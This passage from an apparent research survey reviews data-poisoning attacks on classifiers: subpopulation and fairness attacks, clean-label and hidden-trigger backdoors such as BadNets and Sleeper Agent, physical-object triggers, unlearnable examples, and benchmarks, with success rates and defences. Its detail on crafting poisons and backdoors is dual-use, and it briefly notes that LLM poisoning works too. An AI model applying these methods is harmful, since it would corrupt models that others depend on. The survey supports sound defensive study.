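| Worst cluster, α = 1 | 73.8 | 50.0 | 20.4 |
| Mean of worst five, α = 1 | 61.6 | 38.5 | 12.9 |
| Worst cluster, α = 2 | 74.2 | 45.5 | 50.6 |
| Mean of worst five, α = 2 | 62.7 | 43.2 | 30.3 |

The paper's introduction says the 74-point result took 126 poisons, but its results table gives a mean size of 144 for the worst cluster. The 126 may come from the wrong row, since the worst cluster for a smaller network has a mean size of 126.8. Both numbers are between 0.5% and 0.6% of the training set. On UTKFace, 29 poisons were enough for the 50-point result.

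The attack still worked on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, which was trained from scratch. The network lost 34.8 points on its worst cluster at α = 1 and 53.5 at α = 2.

These figures cover only the worst-hit clusters. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, the average falls from 61.6 points over the worst five clusters to 51.8 over the worst ten, and the paper gives no average over all 100. Choosing the worst clusters by their test results also inflates the figures a little, because a cluster can rank high partly by chance. The worst UTKFace cluster probably had only about 25 test images, which gives a standard error of about 10 points. An attacker who can choose any group may care only about the worst case, but one targeting a particular group should expect less damage.

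Collateral damage on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.3 percentage points over the five worst clusters. Because it applies to almost all of the 10,000 test images, it amounts to about 130 extra errors. A typical one of those clusters has about 70 test images, and the target damage there amounts to about 45 extra errors. The attack therefore raised the error rate much more inside the target cluster than outside it, but most of the extra errors were still outside. On IMDB, collateral damage never exceeded 1 percentage point.

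When Jagielski and colleagues found the clusters with ResNet-50 instead of the victim's own architecture, target damage on VGG-16 dropped to about 16 points. They conclude that knowing the architecture helps but isn't necessary. Oddly, the damage barely changed with the number of poisons (16.5 points at α = 0.5 and 16.6 at α = 2 for the worst cluster) or between the worst cluster and the average of the worst ten. Both made a large difference in the other CIFAR-10 tests.

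### Improving the poisons

For images, the attacker can also adjust the pixels of the mislabelled examples. Jagielski and colleagues tried this with influence functions and with a method they call gradient optimisation, which leaves out the Hessian and needs less computation. The changes could be any size as long as every pixel value stayed valid. The table shows average target damage over ten UTKFace groups at α = 1.

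| | Last-layer training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 8.4 | 23.5 |
| Gradient optimisation | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| Influence functions | 38.6 | too slow to run |

With last-layer training, influence functions did more than four times as much damage as label flipping. However, each influence-function attack took about 5.4 hours, compared with 40 seconds for gradient optimisation. With full fine-tuning, gradient optimisation did less damage than leaving the pictures unchanged, which fits the finding that influence estimates become unreliable in deep networks. The most damaging attacks in the paper, those on fully fine-tuned networks, are therefore the simplest.

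An attacker with a fixed list of targets can also do better when the targets belong to the same group. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching with 500 poisons to attack 30 CIFAR-10 pictures at once. The attack succeeded on an average of 7.2% of the pictures when they were chosen at random from one class, and 13.4% when they came from one cluster within a class. Similar pictures presumably have similar gradients, so the same poisons can work on more of them. Results varied widely across the 24 attacks of each kind, and the best cluster attack succeeded on 95% of its targets.

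A clean-label attack on an unseen group is harder. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) tries one on a species of bird, using 20 photographs to craft the poisons and the rest to measure success. Its method did better than the alternatives tested, but it only suits groups whose members look alike.

### Why no algorithm may be able to stop it

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learners cannot be defended against subpopulation attacks. They assume that the data consist of k separate groups and that the learner knows which group each example belongs to. The learner gives each group the single label that produces the fewest errors on that group's training examples, ignoring all other groups. They call such a learner locally dependent.

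The attacker finds the smallest group and adds copies of its examples with flipped labels. If the group had 200 examples labelled "cat", it now also has 200 labelled "dog". The training data would be the same if the "dog" examples were genuine and the "cat" examples were the poisons, so the learner can do no better than guess. One more poison would make "dog" the majority label.

With n training examples in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k examples, so the attacker needs at most n/k poisons to create the tie. For 25,000 examples and 100 groups, the limit is 250 poisons, or 1% of the clean data.

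Real groups differ in size, and the attack gets cheaper if one of them is rare. If the rarest group makes up a fraction γ of the population, fewer than 2γn poisons are very likely to be enough. In the paper's example, a dataset of 1,000 has five groups, the rarest of which makes up 1%. The n/k bound allows for 200 poisons, while the second bound says that 20 will do with a probability of at least 99.3%. (The standard inequality gives a slightly weaker guarantee than the one printed, but the exact probability here is about 99.8%.)

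Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem may not describe practice. First, real learners may not decide group by group. The paper's experiments suggest this, since no group fell to 0% accuracy even when poisons outnumbered genuine members two to one. Second, the theorem covers only defences that run without human input. People could assemble a diverse, carefully labelled validation set and notice that one group's accuracy had collapsed, although they would need some idea of which groups to check.

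The theorem therefore applies to deep networks only to the extent that they resemble a locally dependent learner. Earlier theory shows that nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear models with more weights than examples behave this way. Among neural networks, this has been proved only for certain shallow, wide ones.

### Which groups are vulnerable?

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for properties that make a group easy to attack. They used linear support vector machines, which train quickly enough for thousands of attacks. They measured difficulty as the number of poisons needed to make the model misclassify half the group, divided by the size of the clean training set. Their attacks could choose the poisons' features as well as their labels.

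How hard a group was to attack could be predicted from the smallest increase in loss on the clean training data, over the clean model's loss, at which a model misclassifies at least half the group. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on it did not predict difficulty. A small increase means that some model can fail on the group while doing almost as well on everything else, so the clean data do little to counteract the poison. A group near the decision boundary may still be hard to attack if other data surround it, because moving the boundary past the group would misclassify those data too.

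The amount of poison needed can differ greatly between groups. In one artificial dataset with well-separated classes, the attack needed poisons equal to about 5% of the training set for the easiest of the four groups shown and almost 36% for the hardest. In the UCI Adult data, Rose and colleagues compared two similarly sized groups of women in clerical jobs, both of which the classifier had labeled perfectly before poisoning. The attack needed 7% for women whose relationship status was "not in family" and 2% for those listed as "unmarried". Groups tended to be easier to attack if many people with the same attributes had high incomes, but difficulty still varied widely among groups with similar shares of high earners.

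Linear models seem to need many more poisons than deep networks do. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), making linear models misclassify nearly all of a cluster of low-income people took about 1,630 to 2,430 poisons, with 15,682 clean training examples. For one cluster that took 1,866, the paper proves that no attack could produce the same model with fewer than about 1,667. The comparison with VGG-16 is rough, because these clusters were larger and the attacker wanted almost complete failure. But a linear model's boundary is flat, so it can't bend around a single group.

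### Are larger models easier to attack?

If flexibility makes a model vulnerable, larger networks should be more vulnerable. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues tested this in *Fragile Giants* (2024) with 1,626 poisoning experiments. They used UCI Adult, CivilComments (online comments classified as toxic or not) and CelebA (celebrity photographs classified by gender), and used annotations to define the groups. Their attacker flipped the labels of existing training examples instead of adding new ones.

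When the group had two flipped labels for every correct one, average target damage was 89% higher on the largest model than on the smallest for Adult, 45% higher for CivilComments and 22% higher for CelebA. When flipped and correct labels were equal in number, damage did not differ between the CelebA models. The trend also had many exceptions. DistilBERT, the largest CivilComments model, was at least as accurate as the smallest on 11 of the 32 poisoned groups.

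Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. In a group of 314 non-toxic comments annotated "buddhist", the target damage was 2 points for BERT Tiny and 82 points for the larger BERT Medium. In large groups, the attack did similar damage to every model. It did little damage to the smallest groups, averaging 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

The result for small groups is hard to reconcile with the theorem. A locally dependent learner would fail on any group with two thirds of its labels false, but these networks evidently classified small annotated groups using what they had learned from other data.

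Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups are easier to poison, while Rose and colleagues found no effect of size. These results may not conflict, because Gupta and colleagues set the number of poisons in proportion to group size, so larger groups received more poisons, whereas Rose and colleagues counted how many poisons each group needed. The two studies also used very different models, and neither shows that an attacker with a fixed number of poisons should prefer a large group.

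Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, suggest another condition, that the network can tell who belongs to the group. They studied biased labelling rather than deliberate attacks, but their procedure resembles label flipping. In each dataset, they relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They also trained separate networks to predict group membership and scored them by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

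Where the AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy fell increasingly for the mislabelled group but mostly held steady for the other group. A network that can't separate the groups has to learn one rule for both, so the correct labels in the other group dilute the false ones. This plausibly explains when networks become locally dependent. However, all the cases above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all those below were photographs of skin or retinas, so the type of image or the size of the dataset could explain part of the difference.

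### Attacks on fairness

When the group consists of people who share a race, sex or age, a subpopulation attack is also an attack on fairness. On UCI Adult, FeatureMatch with α = 2 lowered accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for the group that was easiest to attack, Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band. For white people aged 30 to 45, it fell by 15.2 percentage points. The face classifier received only pixels, so it must have learned information about race and age from them.

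In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that detects signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They chose one demographic group at a time and changed some of its positive labels to "no finding". The network then missed more cases in that group, and the bias usually persisted on X-rays from two other collections. By their measure, women were somewhat more vulnerable than men, and patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group. Changing labels for patients aged 60 to 80 also worsened results for those aged 40 to 60, presumably because their X-rays look similar.

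Kulkarni and colleagues go too far in calling the attack undetectable and highly selective. Their vulnerability score compares the model's performance on one group with its performance overall. With only two groups, if the model does worse than its overall figure on one, it must do better on the other, so the favourable score for men when women are attacked doesn't show that men were unaffected. A hospital could also discover the attack if it checked accuracy by sex and age on correctly labelled X-rays. Checking against the validation labels would be less likely to reveal it, because the attacker in this experiment had changed those too.

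Other attacks directly aim to create a gap between groups. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses gradients to craft poisons that widen this gap, including when the attacker has only a substitute for the victim's model. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) label poisons from the advantaged group favourably and those from the disadvantaged group unfavourably. They prove that enough of these poisons, with all other attributes chosen at random, make a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each attribute separately, decide by group membership alone. The proof places no limit on the number of poisons. In experiments that did limit the number, the attack often produced larger gaps than earlier attacks, with a similar or slightly greater loss of accuracy.

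*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) finds that models trained to be fair, in the sense of having similar error rates across groups, become more susceptible to poisoning as the permitted gap in error rates shrinks. A likely reason is that the constraint gives examples from a small group, including any poisons, more influence.

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras (2025) found a similar problem with methods that try to improve accuracy on minority groups without group labels. These methods give more weight in training to examples that seem to come from a minority. They can't distinguish these examples from poisons, so they give poisons more weight too, which in one case raised an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Defences that remove suspicious examples also discard minority data, which in one case lowered group robustness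 from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem, because both use similar signs to identify unusual examples.

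## Can crafted images plant hidden triggers or ruin accuracy?

Crafted training images can make a network fail on a chosen target or group. They can also plant a backdoor, which a trigger activates at test time, or ruin accuracy on ordinary images. A few hundred altered images can plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, but the best-known clean-label attacks on overall accuracy work only if the attacker alters nearly the whole training set.

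### Backdoors with wrong labels

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The trainer is the attacker, so they control the labels and the training settings as well as the images. They copy some training images, add the trigger to the copies, give them the label the attacker wants, and train on them alongside the originals.

Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in one corner as the trigger on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Every network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the images with the pixel, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

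The researchers then attacked a traffic sign detector. It classified about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Using a picture of a bomb instead worked on 94% of stop signs, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88% to 76%, which a customer who checked each class might notice. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

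The backdoor partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network's last three layers on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy was 75% without the trigger and 62% with it. Fine-tuning designed as a defence often cuts the success of recent backdoors to near zero, according to Wang, Li and Wong (2026) in *DSA*, although their own wrong-label attack largely survives it.

### Making the image harder to learn than the trigger

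An outsider who only contributes data can use the same method if the victim accepts the false labels. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that 75 mislabelled images with a trigger, 0.15% of CIFAR-10, were enough to plant a backdoor. But such images are easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, all visibly mislabelled.

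The obvious fix of putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's target class, such as "bird", hardly works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of a class's images, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can recognise the birds by their content, so they soon produce only tiny gradients, and training does little to link the trigger to the class.

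Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. In their more effective method, they altered each bird image to raise the loss of a separate, already trained network, as in an adversarial example. The straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values was at most 300. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 5 levels out of 255 each. A person still sees a bird, but to the network the image now resembles another class, and the trigger is the easiest feature to learn that fits the label.

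With 75 of these poisons, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. The network's loss on the poisons was low throughout training but stayed high on the same images without the trigger, which is good evidence that the network classified the poisons by the trigger. Adding a little random noise to the images instead helped the attack slightly, but heavy noise made it worse. Turner and colleagues suggest that heavy noise leaves no content for the trigger to override, so the network learns only a weak association that fails on clear test images.

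The trigger in these first tests was a visible black-and-white pattern in one corner, and random cropping and flipping during training made it almost useless. Turner and colleagues fixed both problems by fading the pattern and repeating it in all four corners. The attack then needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 6% of one class. Using the pattern at full strength at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint version had exceeded 20%.

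### Hiding the trigger until the attack

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) adapts feature collision from *Poison Frogs* to keep the trigger out of the training data. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label images from a source class as "terrier" when they contain a coloured patch. Each poison looks like a terrier and has that label, but its features are close to those of a source-class image with the patch.

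A poison made to match one such image in feature space would work only for that image, with the patch in that position. The attacker therefore crafts 100 poisons together. In every round, they take new source images, paste the patch at random places, and pair each image with the nearest unpaired poison in feature space. They then move each poison's features towards those of its paired image, without changing any pixel by more than 16 levels.

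Saha and colleagues tested this by training only the last layer of an AlexNet on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 800 clean images per class. The patch covered less than 2% of the image. On source images with the patch, accuracy averaged 98.7% for clean networks and 43.7% for poisoned ones. The poisoned networks were still 98.2% accurate on clean images. The wrong-label method of Gu and colleagues did about equally well with the same number of poisons, lowering accuracy on patched source images to 42.4%.

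This attack has the same weakness as *Poison Frogs*. Saha and colleagues crafted poisons on the features of an earlier layer and retrained the three layers after it. Accuracy on patched images was then 65%, compared with 50% when they retrained only the last layer. (Lower accuracy is better for the attacker.)

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extended hidden triggers to networks trained from scratch. It uses gradient matching, but replaces the gradient for a single target with the average gradient for many source images that have the patch and the attacker's label. It poisons the images with the largest training gradients and retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data four times during crafting, so that the poisons suit a network that has already begun to learn from them.

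With 500 poisons (1% of CIFAR-10) and an ε of 16, the attack succeeded on 85% of patched source images when the victim and the surrogate were both ResNet-18. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.15 points. The success rate was 34% without retraining the surrogate or selecting the images, 25% with only 50 poisons, and 37% with 500 poisons and an ε of 8. Success varied widely between pairs of classes.

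On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned, which again meant about half of one class.

Souri and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on poisons made with the two older clean-label methods, and both succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. The comparison puts Turner and colleagues' method at a disadvantage. That method leaves a trace of the trigger in the poisons, and Souri and colleagues faded its changes to stay within the pixel limit. The result does show that a visible trace matters to how well the method works.

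Several defences weakened *Sleeper Agent*, but they reduced accuracy by varying amounts. Two lowered its success rate to about 15% or less, but accuracy on clean images dropped from 92% to between 70% and 72%. Souri and colleagues conclude that effective defences reduce accuracy too much to be attractive. However, one filter that removes images with unusual features cut the success rate from 85% to 37% and kept accuracy at 90%.

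### Sunglasses and tennis balls as triggers

A digital patch is of little use to someone standing in front of a camera, so Dao, Doan and Wong used ordinary objects as triggers in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (AAAI 2026). They photographed volunteers with accessories and a cat with household objects, then altered correctly labelled images of another person or animal so that training on them would have a similar effect to training on mislabelled photographs of the trigger.

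The table shows success rates for their gradient-matching version, with an ε of 16. In each case, the attacker altered 26 to 30 images, about 10% of one class.

| Trigger | Last-layer training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses (faces) | 95.2% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard (faces) | 99.3% | 100% |
| Tennis ball (cat) | 95.1% | 75.3% |
| Phone (cat) | 87.1% | 61.5% |

For the cat, the clean-label attack did slightly better than adding mislabelled photographs of the trigger. Adding mislabelled photographs succeeded 73% of the time with the tennis ball and 56% with the phone under full fine-tuning. Dao and colleagues suggest that a few mislabelled photographs can't show an object at every position and size, whereas optimised poisons can combine features from many photographs.

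These rates are probably somewhat too high for new photographs, because the attacker crafted the poisons using half of the trigger photographs and the test included all of them. Each trigger was also tested on only one pair of classes. An earlier version, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), tried the tennis ball with five other animals and a less refined method, and gradient matching succeeded only 10% to 36% of the time.

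The attacker also needs to know the victim's architecture. Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded 81.5% of the time on another ResNet-18 but less than 1% of the time on three other architectures, including a transformer. Crafting on all four architectures together raised the rate to between 87% and 94% on the three convolutional networks and 37% on the transformer. This test doesn't show whether the attack works on an unknown architecture, because the four used for crafting always included the victim's.

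An everyday trigger can also go off by accident. In the 2024 version, unintended objects or people sometimes made the network give the attacker's label, which could alert the victim. For one pair of faces, a network trained without added trigger images already misclassified 26% of the photographs that included sunglasses. The researchers suspect this happened because the person whose label the attacker wanted wore similar glasses in some training photographs.

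### Unlearnable examples

When Turner and colleagues put their trigger on all 5,000 training images of a class, the network learned to rely on the trigger alone and misclassified every clean image of that class. "Unlearnable examples" are designed to cause this failure in every class. Each training image gets a small change, called a shortcut, that reveals its label. The network learns the shortcuts instead of the images' content, so it fails on clean test images, which have no shortcuts.

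For example, suppose a linear classifier uses two features. The first is content, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for fish. The second is a fine pattern that people don't notice, which is 1 or −1 at random in natural images. An attacker adds 10 to the pattern in every training image of a dog and subtracts 10 in every image of a fish. If both weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 gives weights of 0.1 on content and 1 on the pattern.

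| Image | Features (content, pattern) | Score (positive means "dog") |
|---|---|---|
| Altered training dog | (1, 9) or (1, 11) | 9.1 or 11.1 |
| Clean test dog | (1, 1) | 1.1 |
| Clean test dog | (1, −1) | −0.9 |

The training loss is already close to zero, so the weights will barely change with more training. Yet the classifier gets half of the clean images wrong, no better than guessing. If nobody had altered the images, the same step would have put all the weight on content, and the classifier would have gotten every image right.

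This example uses a class-wise change, the same for every image in a class. A trainer can estimate such a change from the average image of the class and subtract it. Sample-wise changes, which differ from image to image, are harder to remove.

Two attacks from 2021 compute a separate change for each image, but in opposite ways. *Unlearnable Examples*, by Hanxun Huang and colleagues, alternates between training a surrogate network and changing the images to lower its loss. These changes, called error-minimising noise, leave the victim network with almost nothing to learn from the images' content. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, by Fowl and colleagues, instead takes a network trained on clean images and changes the images to raise its loss. A likely reason this also works is that the changes add features of other classes, which the victim then learns to associate with the wrong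 labels.

*Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2026) reran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images was 93.9% accurate. Training on images with error-minimising noise lowered this to 32.5%, and the error-maximising attack lowered it to 12.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reported a similar 31% for the error-minimising attack but 77% for the error-maximising one, using a pretrained ResNet-50. The error-maximising attack may therefore depend much more than the error-minimising one on the victim's network and training.

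Hapuarachchi and Xiong also checked how simple the shortcuts are by fitting a linear classifier directly to the pixels. It could fit only 48% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but almost 100% of those with error-minimising noise. A trainer could use this test to detect tampering, but it would miss autoregressive noise, which ruins training even though the linear classifier fits only 49% of the altered images.

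### How much of the dataset has to change?

Leaving even a fifth of the training images clean prevents most of the loss in accuracy. The next table shows accuracy on clean test images in the experiments by Huang, Styborski and colleagues. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained only on the clean training images.

| Share altered | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | Clean part only |
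|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| 60% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| 80% | 85.8% | 88.1% | 77.4% |
| 100% | 32.5% | 12.5% | none |

When the training set includes clean images, the shortcut no longer gives the right answer for every image, so the network has to learn some content. When altered images made up 80% of the set, they raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points over training on the clean images alone, so they were not truly unlearnable. The metagradient attack by Engstrom and colleagues needed far fewer altered images, but it was not a clean-label attack.

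### Can they protect personal images?

Many researchers present unlearnable examples as protection for people whose pictures companies collect without permission. People alter their photographs slightly before posting them, so that friends see nothing odd but anyone who trains on them gets a poor classifier. One person's photographs are a tiny part of a scraped dataset, so they can't ruin the model. At best, the alterations prevent the trainer from gaining anything from those photographs, and the results for partly altered datasets cast doubt even on that.

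The owner also has to alter the images before the trainer chooses a countermeasure. The trainer can use adversarial training, which keeps the network from relying on fragile patterns. The trainer can also convert the images to greyscale and compress them heavily as JPEGs, which discards much of the colour and fine detail that carries the shortcut.

| CIFAR-10 training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Greyscale and JPEG |
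|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9% | 89.6% | 82.4% |
| Error-minimising | 32.5% | 89.3% | 82.1% |
| Error-maximising | 12.5% | 85.7% | 81.1% |

Both countermeasures remove nearly all the protection, but adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data by about 4 points and compression lowers it by about 11. Adversarial training also takes far more computation. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe another countermeasure that adds random noise to the altered images, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and the protective changes.

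Newer methods resist some countermeasures but not others. The One-Pixel Shortcut changes the same single pixel in every image of a class. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's test, an adversarially trained network reached only 12% accuracy against it. But in tests by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, accuracy recovered to 85% when the trainer used CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another.

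Huang, Styborski and colleagues' own method blurs the images in each class with a different filter and then sharpens them imperfectly, leaving a class-specific pattern across each one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at or below 32% with all five countermeasures they tried, which did not include cleaning with a diffusion model. It reached 43% when the network first learned features without labels. The method gave the strongest protection in their comparison, but like the 2021 attacks, it is much less effective when some training images are left clean. With 20% left clean, accuracy rose to 86%.

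## How strong are the attacks outside the papers that introduced them?

Most of the success rates so far come from the researchers who designed the attacks, and each group chose its own networks, training methods and limits on pixel changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the same tests on six attacks to compare them fairly. Most of the attacks did much worse than in their original settings, and none came first in every test.

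### Six attacks under the same conditions

Four of the six attacks are targeted: feature collision, Convex Polytope, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. The other two are clean-label backdoors: the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues. In every test the attacker has the weights of one network and may change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. Every attack uses the same randomly chosen target and base images. Most results are averages over 100 trials.

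For last-layer training, the victim takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from those of CIFAR-10, and trains the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which are poisons. The attacker uses a ResNet-18, and the victim uses either the same network or one the attacker hasn't seen, a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2. For training from scratch, 500 of the 50,000 training images are poisons, and the result is an average over all three architectures.

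| Attack | Original paper | Original set-up, rerun | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unseen networks | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 100% (last layer), about 60% (fine-tuning) | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | about 50% or more on most victims | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 42.5% with 5 poisons | not run | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | 90% on ResNet-18 | not run | not run | not run | 26% |
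| Label-consistent backdoor | over 50% for half the classes | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 56% | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The "rerun" column gives the results when Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated one of the original experiments for each attack. For feature collision, this was full fine-tuning with 50 blended poisons. All four reruns worked well, so the original results were not flukes. (The paper's appendix gives lower benchmark rates for four attacks under last-layer training, such as 16% instead of 22% for feature collision. The top three attacks against the known network are in the same order either way.)

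Bullseye Polytope's success rate depended the most on whether the attacker knew the victim's network. When the victim trained only the last layer, no attack had a success rate above 10% against unseen networks. When the victim trained the whole network from scratch, only gradient matching exceeded 3%, and it worked best when the victim used the same architecture as the attacker.

The second dataset was TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in all 100 trials against the known network and in 10.5% against unseen ones. When the victim trained from scratch with the attacker's architecture, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, but 25 trials per attack are too few to tell which is better. The budget of 250 poisons was 0.25% of the data, but half of the images in one class.

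The low rates on unseen networks are partly due to using a single surrogate. When the attacker crafted 250 poisons on several architectures, feature collision succeeded on 69% of unseen networks and Convex Polytope on 37%. With 50 poisons, the rates were similar, at 20% and 22%. Using several surrogates therefore doesn't by itself give Convex Polytope the advantage that Zhu and colleagues reported. But using 250 poisons in this test meant poisoning every image of the class, which is more than an outsider could expect to control.

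### Which choices had raised the success rates?

Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed the original experiments one feature at a time. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Change | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard training methods | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
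| ResNet-18 instead of the original network | 4 | already used | 80 | 18 |
| Pretraining on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | already tested | 2 |

"Standard training methods" combines data augmentation, rescaling of the pixel values, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The paper concludes that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but its own results support this only for Convex Polytope. With augmentation and rescaling but still with Adam, that attack succeeded 37% of the time, and switching to SGD cut this to 12%. For feature collision, the rate was 42% with Adam and 51% with SGD, so the whole drop came from the other changes. (The main text gives 19% instead of 12% for Convex Polytope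 with SGD.)

A real victim has good reason to use these methods, since they raised the accuracy of the small AlexNet from 74% to 86%.

The label-consistent backdoor's result of 1% is weaker evidence against the attack than it seems, because the rerun put the trigger in only one corner. Turner and colleagues put it in all four so that it would survive augmentation. A trigger's pattern and size can also matter a great deal. Replacing this backdoor's pattern with the one from the hidden-trigger attack lowered its success rate from 86% to 2%. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time with a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of the image, and 20% of the time with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels.

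Feature collision probably fails at the stricter pixel limit because the limit prevents each poison from containing a faint copy of the target. The same limit weakened Convex Polytope only slightly, and that attack improved when the pretraining data no longer overlapped with the victim's data. It is still fair to criticize the early experiments for the overlap.

Hand-picked classes did not inflate the results. *Poison Frogs* mostly made classifiers label airplanes as frogs, and the Convex Polytope experiments made them label frogs as ships. In the reruns, the attacks' success rates on these pairs were 80% and 83%, respectively, compared with 92% and 88% on random pairs. Random pairs are still worth testing because success varies between pairs.

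The attacks also depend on the exact target picture. Flipping it left to right after crafting the poisons reduced feature collision's success rate to 7% and Convex Polytope's to 40%. Crafting the poisons on several photographs of the same object, as in the Bullseye Polytope experiments, reduces this dependence.

### The same percentage in datasets of different sizes

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether poison budgets stated as percentages allow fair comparisons. They kept the poisoned share of the training set at 1%, varied the set's size, and otherwise used each attack's original set-up.

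| Training images (poisons) | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5) | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 2,500 (25) | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 10,000 (100) | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 50,000 (500) | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex Polytope is the best attack in the first row and the worst in the last, and the reverse is true of the label-consistent backdoor. A paper could therefore make either look better by choosing the dataset size. Convex Polytope's original test used 500 images, the size at which it is strongest. It probably weakens on larger datasets because they contain more ordinary images that resemble the target, which keep the target's classification from changing. The label-consistent backdoor seems to need a minimum number of poisons, since its success rate rose from 4% with 200 to 68% with 400. However, its weakness on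 small datasets may also come from training the victims from scratch, because a network trained on 500 images classifies poorly with or without poison.

Under the benchmark's own conditions for last-layer training, Convex Polytope's success rate peaked at 33% with 2,500 images and fell to 4% or less with 25,000 or more. Feature collision's success rate varied between 2% and 23% with no trend.

Adding clean data can make a fixed set of poisons more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read handwritten digits. They added a white corner patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The other training images were correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When the researchers put the patch on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified 9.8% of them as "7". After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images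 of 0 to 4 to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%.

In the first training set, every digit from 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label "7", so the network could learn the label from the digit's shape. The clean digits ruled that out, so only the patch could predict the label. These poisons had false labels and a trigger, so the result may not apply to targeted clean-label attacks, but it shows that a lower percentage of poisons need not mean a weaker attack. In language models, the number of poisons can also matter more than their share, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

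### Tests from 2025 and 2026

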